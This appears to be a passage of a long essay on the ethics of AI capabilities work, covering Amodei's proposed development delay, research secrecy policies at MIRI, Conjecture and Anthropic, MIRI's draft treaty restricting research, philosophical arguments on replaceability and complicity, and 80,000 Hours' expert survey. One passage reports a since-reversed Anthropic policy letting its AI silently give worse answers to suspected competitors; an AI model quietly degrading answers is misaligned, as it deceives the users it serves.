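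He was more specific about what companies should do in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November. He still thought stopping AI development was neither possible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might develop advanced AI first. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that he wanted a law requiring developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help improve future ones. Anthropic itself would wait 14 days. The company had also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, and said this had helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security issues. Earlier that month, METR had reported that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI.

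Critics who wanted a longer delay were unimpressed. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 km/h. He thinks the driver should stop, and that Amodei is offering to slow down to 85. He supposes there might be six more generations of Claude between the start of rapid self-improvement and dangerous capabilities. A 14-day delay for each would total 12 weeks, and the real delay would probably be shorter because researchers could keep working with older models while they waited. Lifland wants developers to pause AI research as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate with China. If China is determined to race regardless, he would resume development, but only as fast as necessary to stay ahead.

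Other critics doubted that the delay meant much. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic can check when the company had planned to start training. Anthropic also went public 11 days before the essay came out, and its shares rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement. Still, Tech Trenches accepts that the company probably did postpone something, because it had already mentioned the delay in its October filing for investors, where a false statement could have had legal consequences.

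The strongest opposition to slowing down came from governments. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected Amodei's proposal in September, saying "whoever wins AI wins". The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and protect American dominance. A government that expects the other to keep racing has a reason to refuse, even if it would prefer that both slow down.

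Bostrom also lists ways an official pause could go wrong. Research might move to less careful countries or into secret military programmes. A pause that comes too early might make people less willing to accept another one when it would help more. A temporary ban could also become permanent. These are serious objections to a badly designed law, but few apply to a researcher who turns down a job. Someone less careful may do the work instead, but her decision won't drive research into secret military programmes or lead to a permanent ban.

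## Does keeping results private reduce the harm?

An AI researcher can still limit who learns what she finds. Expert 5 in the 80,000 Hours collection states this as a rule: "Closed is cooperating. Open is defecting." The expert advises people to get a clear statement from an employer that its research will always stay closed, and to avoid teams whose members would be sad about not publishing.

Expert 6 lists disclosure as one of six considerations, along with others such as whether the work helps alignment research. Keeping work private can sometimes remove all the harm, but Expert 6 warns that such precautions can be "brittle" and can also reduce the benefits. On balance, Expert 6 thinks work on bottlenecks to AGI is probably harmful if researchers make it public, though not obviously so.

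### Who gains from a secret?

Suppose company A will build AGI in 60 months and company B in 66. One of them discovers a training method that would save either company a month.

| | AGI arrives after | A's lead over B |
|---|---|---|
| No discovery | 60 months | 6 months |
| A discovers it and keeps it secret | 59 months | 7 months |
| A discovers it and publishes | 59 months | 6 months |
| B discovers it and keeps it secret | 60 months | 5 months |
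| B discovers it and publishes | 59 months | 6 months |

If the company closest to AGI makes a discovery that speeds up its work by a month, AGI arrives a month sooner even if the company keeps the discovery secret. Secrecy only lengthens its lead, which it could use for safety work but doesn't have to. If anyone else makes the discovery, keeping it secret prevents the whole month of speedup. So Expert 5's rule does the most good at universities and smaller companies, and the least at the leading company.

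Expert 3 similarly thinks that even a very private team is probably "burning time that we need" when it advances capabilities. The expert makes an exception for advances that follow necessarily from the slowest parts of alignment research, if the team keeps them private and could tell that its system was unsafe. But several teams may believe they meet that standard, and the most overoptimistic one could cause a disaster.

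Expert 11 would sometimes keep an insight secret from the employer too. The expert says a researcher whose insight would bring AGI forward by six months should probably not reveal it, though she may still do enough good in the job to justify staying. Keeping the insight to herself avoids the problem with company A, but it means hiding her best work from the employer who pays for it.

### How secrets get out

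Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) gives a reason to tell few people. If each of 30 employees has a 95% chance of keeping every secret, the chance that all of them do is 0.95³⁰, or 21%. At 99% each, it is 74%. The calculation assumes that one person's leak doesn't make another's more likely.

People also take what they know to new jobs, as Geoffrey Irving did when he moved from OpenAI to DeepMind. Expert 3 expects many teams to publish "a trail of breadcrumbs" that gives away their insights before they become secretive. They may do this because they think they couldn't hire the best people otherwise.

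A product can show that something is possible even if the company explains nothing, as OpenAI's o1 did for reasoning models. Conjecture therefore counts it as a leak if outsiders learn that the company is merely interested in using a published technique to train networks faster. Outsiders can infer from this interest that the technique may be worth trying.

Someone else may make the same discovery, in which case keeping it private only delays its spread until then. The length of that delay varies a great deal. Chain-of-thought prompting was known only to a small group for a few years, whereas at least three groups improved on FlashAttention-4 within nine months of its release.

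### Three policies and what became of them

In 2018, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI alignment, made most of its research "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning staff would release a result only after an explicit decision, usually because they expected a specific benefit to safety. In MIRI's *2018 Update*, Nate Soares, its executive director, explains that the researchers were trying to clear up basic confusions about alignment and couldn't predict where a new concept would lead. It would be safe to publish a concept like interval arithmetic, which tracks the possible error in a calculation without making the calculation faster. But a new concept might instead resemble probability theory, which was central to developing programs that recognise cats in photographs, even though it can't do this by itself.

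MIRI also thought secrecy would help its researchers think. Some had noticed that they avoided ideas whose possible uses they hadn't yet checked. They said they could think more freely at retreats where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside the group. MIRI expected secrecy to make hiring, fundraising and getting feedback harder, but to speed up its research overall.

Two years later, in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the private research he had been most excited about, a search for a basis for AI other than the usual machine learning, had "largely failed". He wasn't sure whether MIRI had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the theory was wrong. MIRI had enough money, having received about $6.4 million that year, and didn't hold its winter fundraiser. If the ideas led nowhere, keeping them private probably prevented little harm. The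 secrecy also kept outsiders from learning from the failure.

Most of MIRI's other research was still private by default in 2020, though it published some theoretical work. In 2023, MIRI shifted its main effort to policy and communications, which depend on reaching the public. MIRI (2024) wrote that it considered an extinction-level catastrophe extremely likely unless governments jointly suspended frontier AI research.

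Conjecture's July 2022 policy sorts projects into secret, private and public. Any new project that could conceivably advance capabilities starts as secret, and each secret project has a written list of everyone who knows about it. A private project can become public only if all its members and a strong majority of trusted outsiders agree. Anyone who leaks on purpose, including senior leaders, loses their job. The company published these rules partly so that others could hold it to them and partly to help organisations with similar rules trust each other.

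Conjecture promised to review the policy every quarter, but outsiders can't easily judge whether it worked, because they can't tell a well-kept secret from a project that never produced anything worth hiding.

Anthropic said in *Core views on AI safety* (2023) that it generally didn't publish its capabilities research because it didn't want to speed up progress. A commenter on the forum post *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety* reported hearing from an employee that the company also wanted to stay near the front in capabilities but not in the lead, so that its safety experiments would be relevant without making the race worse. The commenter doubted that the release of Claude was consistent with this, since Claude seemed to be ahead of other public models.

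Anthropic could easily keep withholding its research because doing so also protected its business. OpenAI stopped describing its training methods too, partly for competitive reasons. If Anthropic ever intended to avoid building the most capable models, it later dropped that plan. It now sells some of the strongest models available, and critics complain that it never clearly announced a change. Secrecy does little to delay AGI when a leading developer keeps the results, because it can use its own discoveries immediately.

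### What secrecy costs

Secrecy slows down safety research as well. MIRI acknowledged that its policy would make it harder to work with outsiders studying the same problems. A commenter discussing *On MIRI's new research directions* thought the policy made sense for an organisation that cared only about its own research, but was a very bad way to build a field.

Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, raises a broader objection to closed research in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (July 2026). He accepts that advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons, but he thinks closed research lets a handful of companies decide who may work on the most advanced AI and what they may study. He cites an Anthropic policy that allowed its AI to silently give worse answers to users who seemed to be training competing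 systems. Anthropic reversed the policy after criticism, but Konwinski objects that the company assumed the decision was its to make.

He also argues that closed research is less safe. "Safety is error correction", he writes, and medicine and aviation improved because people could openly challenge assumptions and find mistakes. However, a mistake that kills everyone can't be corrected afterwards. Aviation is also a more mixed example than he suggests, since investigators publish crash reports while manufacturers keep many details of their engines secret. AI companies could similarly publish their failures and test results without explaining how to train a stronger model. That would allow some outside scrutiny, but researchers would still need the company's permission to study the inside of a frontier model.

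Konwinski's remedy is an open research commons, where researchers would have enough computing power and staff to work at the frontier without joining one of these companies. He expects it to have less money than they do, and hopes the shortage will encourage "breakthrough architectures" as well as new alignment techniques. As with company B's published discovery, the leader could use a new architecture from the commons immediately, and AGI would arrive sooner. Someone who accepts the case for more time would have to weigh AGI's earlier arrival against the benefit of less concentrated power.

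### Article VIII of MIRI's draft treaty

MIRI now wants governments to limit AI training for everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP.

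Article VIII restricts research because limits on compute would soon stop working if algorithms kept improving. Scher and colleagues use a trend in which the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁴ FLOP today would need only 10²² in a little over four years, so anyone could train it without monitoring. A sudden advance would undermine the limits faster. Scher and colleagues cite Ho and colleagues' estimate that the transformer gave a 7.2-fold gain, and a later estimate by Gundlach and colleagues puts it at about 350-fold at large scale.

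The article has two versions. The broader one is *Article VIII* on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Soares and MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky. The narrower one is by Scher and colleagues.

| Kind of research | Restricted in the book's version | Restricted in the November 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| Training methods | Any that improve frontier models or make AI more efficient to develop or use | Those that "significantly" raise general capabilities toward superintelligence or "dramatically" cut the compute needed |
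| Training outside large data centres | Distributed methods and methods suited to consumer hardware | Methods that could produce superintelligence outside monitored facilities or are designed to get around the compute limits |
| AI other than machine learning | All of it | Only what would materially advance superintelligence or undermine verification |
| Chips | Better AI chips and ways to make them | The same |

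An international body would classify restricted research as "Controlled" or "Banned". Controlled research could continue under monitoring. Countries would have to prevent banned research and couldn't fund, teach or publish it.

The book's version would clearly restrict FlashAttention, since it makes training more efficient. Under the narrower version, officials would have to decide whether cutting training time by 15%, or even by two thirds, counts as "dramatic". They could also have failed to restrict the transformer, which was a translation method in 2017, because the narrower version allows research on specific applications that doesn't advance general abilities toward superintelligence.

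### The nuclear precedent

Scher and colleagues compare Article VIII to the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The Act made information about atomic weapons and the production of nuclear fuel secret by default, even if a private citizen discovered it. Lawyers call this the "born secret" doctrine. A government commission could release information it considered safe, and in 1954 Congress allowed companies to see some of the secret information so they could build nuclear power stations.

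US courts have never settled whether the doctrine violates the right to free speech. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from revealing how a hydrogen bomb works, but it dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere.

The comparison with AI is weaker in two ways. In 1946, most of the secret knowledge about nuclear weapons came from one government project, whereas the knowledge behind AI is already spread across companies and universities, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge. Secrecy was also only one of the barriers to building nuclear weapons. Spies helped the Soviet Union test a bomb in 1949, but anyone who learns how a bomb works still needs enriched uranium or plutonium. The equivalent for AI is a large supply of chips, and better algorithms reduce the number needed.

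Another precedent they cite is cautionary. The United States treated encryption software as a military export until 1996, but people now use strong encryption every day.

### Could anyone enforce it?

Scher and colleagues think enforcement is feasible because relatively few people can do this research. They estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, while about 70,000 people attend the main conferences. Inspectors could interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations, and governments could reward whistleblowers. Inspectors would also check that permitted training runs used only approved methods, because an unfamiliar algorithm would suggest that someone had done forbidden research.

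Small teams would be harder to catch. The treaty would let people keep up to 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside monitored facilities. MIRI's *Summary* compares that to the computing cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. Running at 40% of their maximum speed, 16 H100s could do the arithmetic used to train the larger 2017 translation transformer in about an hour. So a small group could invent something as important as the transformer without using a suspicious number of chips. But the group might not recognise what it had, and it would need a large cluster, which the treaty would monitor, to get the full benefit.

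Scher and colleagues accept that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", and expect the restrictions to be somewhat broad within AI. They suggest that penalties may need to be severe. The restrictions could affect safety researchers, since work on understanding models can suggest better designs, as the induction-head research did. A researcher might not know whether her project was restricted until officials had classified it, and they could later change the definition of restricted research.

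The treaty would also concentrate power over research in a council that at first included only the United States and China. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is more dangerous because it could leave between one and ten people in control of a superintelligence. That is a good reason to prefer the treaty to an unregulated race, but it would not protect researchers if the council abused its power.

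### Why a binding rule is different

When one researcher turns down a project, her employer can give it to someone else. If one company stops, its competitors can carry on and take its customers. Scher and colleagues call this a collective action problem, and cite Elon Musk's apparent belief that the race to superintelligence would continue without him. A ban on the project would also stop the researcher's replacement, and a company that obeyed the ban wouldn't fall behind competitors that also obeyed it.

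How much the rule helped would depend on how many countries it covered, though. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but didn't enforce the ban elsewhere, developers in another country would probably catch up in a couple of years. Someone else would still do the work, but even a six-month delay is about 50,000 times as long as the five minutes by which an average researcher speeds up or delays development in a year.

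In November 2025, Scher and colleagues thought the full treaty had too little political support. They suggested that the United States and China start with smaller steps, such as sharing information and telling each other about major training runs in advance.

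## Does it matter morally that someone else would take the job?

Where there is no binding rule, a person who turns down an AI job usually leaves it open for another applicant. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether this makes it acceptable to take a job one considers harmful. Their usual example is weapons research.

In *Utilitarianism For and Against* (1973), a debate with J. J. C. Smart, Bernard Williams describes George, a chemist who has just finished his doctorate and can't find work. George's health is poor, his wife has to support the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist can get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare, which George opposes. If he refuses, the job will go to a rival who has no such scruples and would probably advance the research faster. The older chemist made the offer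 partly because the rival's zeal alarms him.

Utilitarians think the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall. They would tell George to take the job, since his family would be better off and the weapons research would probably go more slowly. Williams doubted this answer. He also objected to the reasoning, because it leaves out the idea that each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves.

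Jonathan Glover (1975), in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, sided with the utilitarians against Williams, but he distrusted scientists who say that someone else would do the work. Someone else is always willing to work as a hired killer or torturer, yet few of us would accept that excuse from one. Glover also distinguished the claim that my contribution is too small to matter from the claim that the same thing will happen whatever I do, which people often confuse. An AI researcher could make either claim ("I only speed things up by five minutes" or "they would just hire someone else"), and the two need different answers.

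### Only the difference counts

Consequentialists, such as utilitarians, judge acts only by their results. For them, the effect of taking a job is the difference between what happens if a person takes it and what happens if she doesn't. *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (MacAskill, 2013) gives the example of Sophie, who could save ten lives a week as a doctor for a charity. If her replacement would save nine, Sophie saves only one extra life a week by taking the job.

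The same subtraction applies to harm. Suppose Sophie becomes an engineer at a petrochemical company and gives much of her salary to charity. If she turned the job down, somebody else would take it and cause at least as much pollution. MacAskill concludes that she makes nobody worse off and benefits the people her donations help. He argues that the people most at risk from climate change would want her to take the job if they understood the situation.

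This argument assumes that Sophie's replacement would do as much harm as she would. George knows exactly who will replace him, but most applicants don't, and an extra applicant for AI jobs probably adds a fraction of a researcher to the field on average. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, points out that each replacement also sets off a chain. George's rival would have done something else if George had taken the job. If the rival would have made paint, George keeps a zealous researcher out of weapons work by taking the job, but if the rival would have joined another weapons laboratory, George mostly changes where he works.

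MacAskill and Todd co-founded 80,000 Hours, which later backed away from simple versions of the argument. Its *'Replaceability' isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)* (2015) warns that, without a much more detailed analysis, nobody should be confident that replaceability makes a job's impact small. It adds that people who suit a job well are probably not very replaceable.

Glover thought the best reply to the weapons scientist was to count the side effects of his choice. A scientist who refuses the job can look for more useful research, which the other applicants may not care about. If he refuses on principle, he makes weapons work slightly less respectable among colleagues who value his opinion. If he takes the job and deliberately works slowly, he has to deceive people constantly, and Glover doubted that anyone could easily confine that habit to one part of life.

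In AI, what matters most may be the other work a person could do. On the earlier estimates, one more researcher would advance the small field of safety research by far more than the five minutes she would speed up AI by working on capabilities. Someone who could do either job therefore gives up much more safety progress by choosing capabilities than the five minutes alone would indicate. But side effects don't always favour refusing, as Glover admitted. A scientist with a large family, no influence and no other prospects might still do more good by accepting, and George nearly fits that description.

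### Is five minutes too small to count?

Glover answered the claim about size with a story. A hundred armed bandits raid a village at lunchtime, and each takes one villager's bowl of 100 beans. A week later they return with guilty consciences, so each bandit takes one bean from each of the 100 bowls. No villager would notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit can claim that he harmed nobody, yet the villagers go as hungry as before. Glover concluded that when a harm comes in degrees, each person is responsible for a share of it, so if a hundred acts together cause a noticeable harm, each has caused a hundredth of it.

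Other harms have a sharp threshold. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, deals with these by multiplying the size of the harm by the chance of triggering it. Suppose a butcher orders another crate of 25 chickens whenever he has sold 25. Most customers could have walked past without changing his order. But if the day's total is an exact multiple of 25, one purchase fewer would have meant one crate fewer. A customer who knows nothing about the day's sales has a 1 in 25 chance of being in that position, so the expected effect of buying a chicken is

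1/25 × 25 = 1 chicken

That is the same as if the butcher ordered one chicken for every chicken he sold.

Kagan also argues that many acts can't add up to a harm if none of them makes a noticeable difference. Imagine a torture machine with 1,000 switches, each of which raises the current very slightly. With no switches on, the victim says he isn't in pain. If each setting felt exactly like the one before, he would still say he isn't in pain with all 1,000 on, but by then he is in agony. So at least one switch must change how he feels.

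In *Consumer Choice and Collective Impact* (2018), Julia Nefsky describes a similar problem for a coffee drinker about to visit her usual coffee shop, having just watched a documentary about child and slave labour. In an earlier reply to Kagan, Nefsky argued that his torture example doesn't prove his point because pain has no sharp boundary, so the victim might change his answer at some switch without feeling any different.

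She also doubts that expected value applies as generally as Kagan hopes. *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020), a critical discussion of her later work, describes her use of Mark Budolfson's argument about slack in supply chains. Suppose the butcher always sells between 105 and 120 chickens a day. He never gets close to 125, and losing one customer would never take him below 100. The average purchase still accounts for nearly one chicken, but a customer who knows these figures can be sure that her purchase changes nothing.

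AI progress mostly resembles the beans example, because each contribution brings later advances forward by a little and these amounts add up. Making AGI arrive five minutes sooner has an effect even if nobody would notice it. The 800 expected lives in the earlier example amount to about a one in ten million chance of deciding whether humanity survives.

AI development has thresholds too, and Kagan's method suits most of them. A team that finishes its code a day late might miss its turn on a cluster of chips and have to wait 30 days for the next one. If a day's delay has a 1 in 30 chance of causing this, the expected delay is still one day. Nefsky's objection applies when people know there is slack. If a team's new chips won't arrive until March, finishing the software in January instead of February may achieve nothing. An employee might know this about one project, but she could hardly know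 it about everything she will do in a year.

The average is a poor guide for the few people whose contributions are decisive. Someone with good evidence of being one of them should use that evidence, just as Kagan's customer should use reliable information about the butcher's sales.

None of this answers the claim that someone else would do the work. Kagan accepts that if he knew for certain that buying a chicken would change nothing, a consequentialist could object only to side effects, such as encouraging others. So if an equally good replacement would certainly do the same work, the expected-value argument gives no reason to refuse the job. *When Is Inefficacy Objectionable* (2020) accepts this conclusion, arguing that if everyone else is determined to cause a harm, there is no point in a futile gesture and the fault lies with them.

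### Complicity

In *Complicity* (2000), the philosopher Christopher Kutz argues that people who deliberately take part in a group's project share responsibility for what the group does, however little difference each of them makes. One of his main examples is the 1945 bombing of Dresden. More than a thousand planes took part, so no single crew made much difference to the fire, but every crew helped destroy the city.

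George's case fits this account well, because the laboratory exists to develop weapons and he would be helping it do so. An engineer who joins a frontier developer also takes part in a shared project, though the project aims to build AGI, not to cause a disaster. The account fits the translation researcher from the first section much less well, because she has no common plan with the people who later use her method to train general models. Kutz found it harder to establish responsibility for harms such as pollution, where many people contribute without acting together.

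Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin take a more causal view in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013). They think an accomplice has to contribute to someone else's wrongdoing, but it can be enough that her contribution might well have been essential, even if the wrong would have happened without her. How much blame she deserves depends on how bad the wrong is, how much she contributed, what she knew, and how far she shared the wrongdoer's purpose.

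Both accounts apply only if there is a wrong to be complicit in. If building AGI quickly is a reasonable gamble, an employee who helps isn't an accomplice. Complicity therefore can't settle whether building AGI sooner is worse, and someone who is unsure about that should also be unsure whether she would be complicit. Complicity also depends on what people know. The inventors of the transformer had little reason in 2017 to think they were contributing to a dangerous race, but someone applying to a frontier developer today can read warnings from its own leaders.

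Lepora and Goodin also think a person can be complicit and still do the right thing. They discuss the aid agencies that worked in refugee camps after the Rwandan genocide of 1994. The killers controlled many of the camps and used the aid to strengthen themselves, but an agency that left would have abandoned refugees who needed food and medicine. If AI research is similar, its medical benefits count in its favour even if the company is behaving recklessly.

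### Constraints against doing harm

Most people think a surgeon may not kill one healthy patient and use his organs to save five others. A moral constraint of this kind forbids harming someone even when the overall result would be better. MacAskill argues that many controversial jobs don't break such a constraint, and compares them with another of Williams's cases. A captain is about to have 20 prisoners shot, but offers to free 19 if Jim, a visitor, shoots the other one. That prisoner would have died anyway, so Jim leaves nobody worse off. Even Williams supposed that Jim should probably shoot.

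In other jobs, a replacement would harm different people. MacAskill imagines a grain trader who gives her earnings away but whose deals unintentionally make food prices less stable for the poor. He argues that if she does less harm than her replacement would, she is like someone who diverts a runaway trolley from five people towards one. Otherwise, she is like a pilot who bombs a munitions factory knowing that some civilians will die. In the second case, the benefit has to be much larger than the harm, so killing 100 civilians to save 101 would not be justified.

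His comparison with the pilot would matter for AI if speeding it up saved slightly more people than it endangered. Suppose a year's delay would cut the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, and advanced AI would prevent 20% of deaths. Speeding up AI by five minutes would then save 120 lives and cause 80 deaths on average. The speedup is better on a simple count of lives, but a constraint might forbid it, because people usually need a stronger justification for causing deaths than for failing to prevent them.

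But the 80 deaths, unlike the pilot's, stand for about a one in 100 million chance of killing everyone. A constraint against every act that might kill somebody would forbid driving to work, while one that ignored very small chances would permit nearly all AI research, even if thousands of researchers together created a serious risk. Defenders of constraints could set a limit in between, but they would have to explain why it applies to AI researchers and not to drivers.

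It is also unclear whether the researcher herself would be doing the harm. Before her discovery could lead to a disaster, other people would have to train a model, decide that it is safe enough and release it. Williams thought the distinction between acting and letting things happen mattered a great deal morally, but was too unclear to rely on heavily in difficult cases. Glover was sceptical of the usual arguments for the distinction.

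MacAskill asks anyone who objects to harmful jobs on these grounds to explain why people admire Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis and used the profits to save about 1,200 Jews. But Schindler deliberately ran his factories inefficiently. To follow his example, an AI researcher would have to do her job badly for years without her employer noticing, and would face the problem of constant deception that Glover described.

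### Integrity

Williams thought consequentialism made people too responsible for each other's choices. If George refuses the job, a consequentialist holds him responsible for the extra weapons research his rival then does, just as if George had done it himself. Williams called this "negative responsibility". He accepted that the prisoners' deaths would in some sense be an outcome of Jim's refusal, but denied that Jim would make the soldiers shoot. The soldiers would be acting on their own aims, and Jim's refusal would only leave them the opportunity.

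A utilitarian could reply that George's distress also counts. Williams answered that a consistent utilitarian should give it little or no weight. For a utilitarian, if taking the job is best, George's feeling that it is wrong is a mistake, and counting mistaken feelings could make a prejudiced majority's discomfort a reason to remove a harmless minority. But George sees his opposition to weapons as part of what he thinks is right, not as an unpleasant feeling to weigh against his salary. Williams thought that a person who treats such convictions as mere feelings loses his integrity.

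Glover compared this view with Alexander Solzhenitsyn's Nobel lecture, which urges people to take no part in lies even if lies rule the world. Glover admired Solzhenitsyn but thought that, as a general rule, this often lets one person avoid taking part in wrongdoing while others suffer for it. He also thought people confuse admiring someone's character with agreeing with what that person does.

MacAskill accepts for the sake of argument that integrity gives George a reason to refuse. He replies that many young people have no deep commitment against the jobs they are considering, and that a commitment can rest on a mistake. Friedrich Engels hated working for a capitalist firm but used his pay to support Karl Marx. MacAskill thinks Engels showed more integrity by staying than he would have by leaving.

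So integrity gives a strong reason to refuse the job to someone like Expert 5 in the 80,000 Hours collection, who already considers it unacceptable to speed up AI. It gives little reason to an applicant who is still working out whether to oppose the job. If she cares most about preventing a catastrophe and thinks she can do more from inside a company, integrity might even favour taking the job. She should then take seriously the risk, which MacAskill also mentions, that people gradually adopt their colleagues' values.

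### What if every applicant reasoned this way?

If 20 applicants each decide that someone else would take the job anyway, the company fills it even if all 20 wish it didn't exist. We could test their reasoning by asking what would happen if everyone did the same, but the answer depends on how we describe the act. It would be terrible if every scientist worked on chemical weapons. But George could describe his act as taking a weapons job that an equally good scientist would otherwise have taken, and if everyone did only that, the weapons would not be developed any sooner.

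Glover takes this argument from David Lyons, who thought that once we describe an act fully, asking what would happen if everyone did it gives the same answer as asking what would happen if one person did. We could leave other people's behaviour out of the description, but then asking about everyone can lead to dangerous choices. A country might disarm because it would be good if every country did, and then be destroyed by one that didn't.

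*When Is Inefficacy Objectionable* proposes that a fairer test of consequentialism is whether people who successfully follow it could together cause harm. The example of the 20 applicants shows that they could. If each applicant expects the others to accept, she adds no harm by accepting too. If each expects the others to refuse, she would add a whole researcher by accepting, so she should refuse. Nobody has a reason to change course in either situation, so the applicants could get stuck in the worse one, where they all accept.

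Talking to each other would help worried researchers, and so would a public promise to refuse the work. Glover adds that behaviour can spread in a spiral, as when a few people sell a currency and others lose confidence in it. A well-known researcher's refusal might start such a spiral in AI. But a promise among worried researchers would not bind the many applicants who think the work is good. It would make recruitment harder and more expensive, but it would not leave every job empty.

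### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg, 2016) describes another problem, which arises when people disagree about whether an act is harmful. If any one of them can act alone, the most optimistic person decides for everyone.

Suppose several researchers know a result that would do more harm than good if it became public. Each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly concluding that publishing would be beneficial. If each acts on her own judgment, the chance that at least one of five researchers publishes is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, even if all of them mean well and judge carefully. With 20 researchers, it is 88%. If the five agreed to follow a majority vote instead, the chance of a harmful release would fall below 1%.

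In early 1939, the physicist Leo Szilard asked colleagues to keep quiet about whether splitting uranium released extra neutrons, which would make a chain reaction possible. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published its results anyway, so the other physicists could no longer keep the finding secret by staying silent.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg advise people in this position to do what the group would decide, for example by discussing the question or following the majority. If they can't consult the others, each should ask what it would mean if she were the only one in favour. Conjecture's policy could create the opposite problem. It let a private project become public only if all its members agreed, so the most pessimistic member could block a useful release.

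This is a good argument against releasing a dangerous result on one's own judgement, because a single release informs everybody and nobody can take it back. It is a weaker argument against taking a job, because one more employee speeds up research only slightly and can resign if she changes her mind. Founding a frontier company is more like releasing a dangerous result, since one optimistic founder can add a competitor whatever everyone else thinks.

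The curse helps explain why refusing a job changes so little. If 20 people could do the work and each has even a small chance of thinking it harmless, somebody will probably accept. That person is also likely to be among the most optimistic of the 20, which is George's problem again. If every cautious applicant refuses, the staff who later decide what to release will be more confident that the work is safe. A cautious applicant might therefore have a reason to join, provided she would have a real say in those decisions.

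## Which jobs does the argument count against?

The argument counts most clearly against jobs that make the largest models stronger or cheaper to train, and least against ordinary student research and work on AI built for a narrow purpose. For many other jobs, the answer depends on how much a person trusts the company and what else the job would let her do, and people who worry about AI disagree about both.

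### What 11 experts advised

The numbered experts in earlier sections all come from one survey. 80,000 Hours asked the 22 people it considered best informed whether someone who wants to reduce AI risk should take a role that also advances capabilities. Eleven answered, all anonymously. Their advice falls roughly into three groups:

| Advice | Experts | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Don't advance capabilities | 3, 5, 9 | Too little time is left to make AGI safe |
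| Judge the project by what it does for safety | 2, 6, 7 | Some work that advances capabilities is worth it anyway |
| Consider the job, with precautions | 1, 4, 8, 10, 11 | Skills, influence or trust between companies can outweigh a small speedup |

Expert 3 adds that if all conscientious people refused capabilities work, they would influence others in the field, and that each one who takes such a job weakens the message. Expert 9 calls it "extremely irresponsible" to speed up AI so that a friendly company gets there first. Expert 5 accepts work in AI, but only at companies that don't advance the frontier of capabilities, open-source anything or draw newcomers into the field.

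Expert 2 thinks a complete solution to AGI safety has to include work that mixes safety and capabilities, such as amplification, in which people use AI systems to help them train and supervise stronger ones. Expert 7 says some capabilities work is worth doing for a big benefit, but that people should be sceptical of it by default.

Expert 11 cares most about whether the first few companies to build very powerful AI will trust each other enough to agree on rules. In Expert 11's view, an employee who honestly makes one company 1% less likely to expect another to betray it has done enough to justify working on capabilities. A 0.1% reduction might not be enough. Hardly anyone could measure such an effect, and Expert 11 advises people who can't judge it to stay out of capabilities research.

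The last group has five experts and the first has three, but these numbers don't show how common each view is, because 80,000 Hours picked people it knew had a range of views, and half of them didn't reply. It thinks the answers probably represent that range. Readers can't check which experts worked for AI companies. The answers date from before June 2023, when 80,000 Hours drew on them for a career review, and Expert 11's example of a model that small companies shouldn't copy was GPT-4. Some of the experts may have changed their minds since.

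### How 80,000 Hours' advice changed

In its first review of jobs at leading AI companies, in June 2023, 80,000 Hours guessed that advancing capabilities was "probably harmful" overall. But it thought many capabilities roles, especially junior ones, would do no harm and might do some good. For people early in their careers, it thought skills and connections mattered more than the work's direct effects. It advised against a few kinds of job unless the applicant felt "awesome" about the company. These included marketing, fundraising, improving hardware and making large models more efficient to train.

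80,000 Hours rewrote the review in August 2024. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (Koehler, 2024) explains that events in the intervening year had made the organisation more concerned. OpenAI's board had fired Sam Altman and then lost control to him within days. Several senior safety staff had left OpenAI, reportedly because they never got the 20% of its compute that it had publicly promised to their work.

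The rewritten version, 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), says the overwhelming majority of jobs at these companies probably speed up progress towards very powerful AI. It now warns against sales, design, human resources and operations as well as research, unless the applicant trusts the company's leaders and structure. It makes exceptions for safety research, some governance work, policies for releasing models safely, and information security. Protecting models from theft can reduce risk even at a reckless company, because the models would still be dangerous if stolen.

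A job in reinforcement learning today doesn't necessarily do less harm than a job in pre-training. The review says work done after pre-training, such as fine-tuning, is generally less likely to bring powerful AI closer than larger training runs, but this guidance is outdated. OpenAI released its first reasoning model a few weeks after the review, and the reinforcement learning used to train such models has since become a major source of new capabilities.

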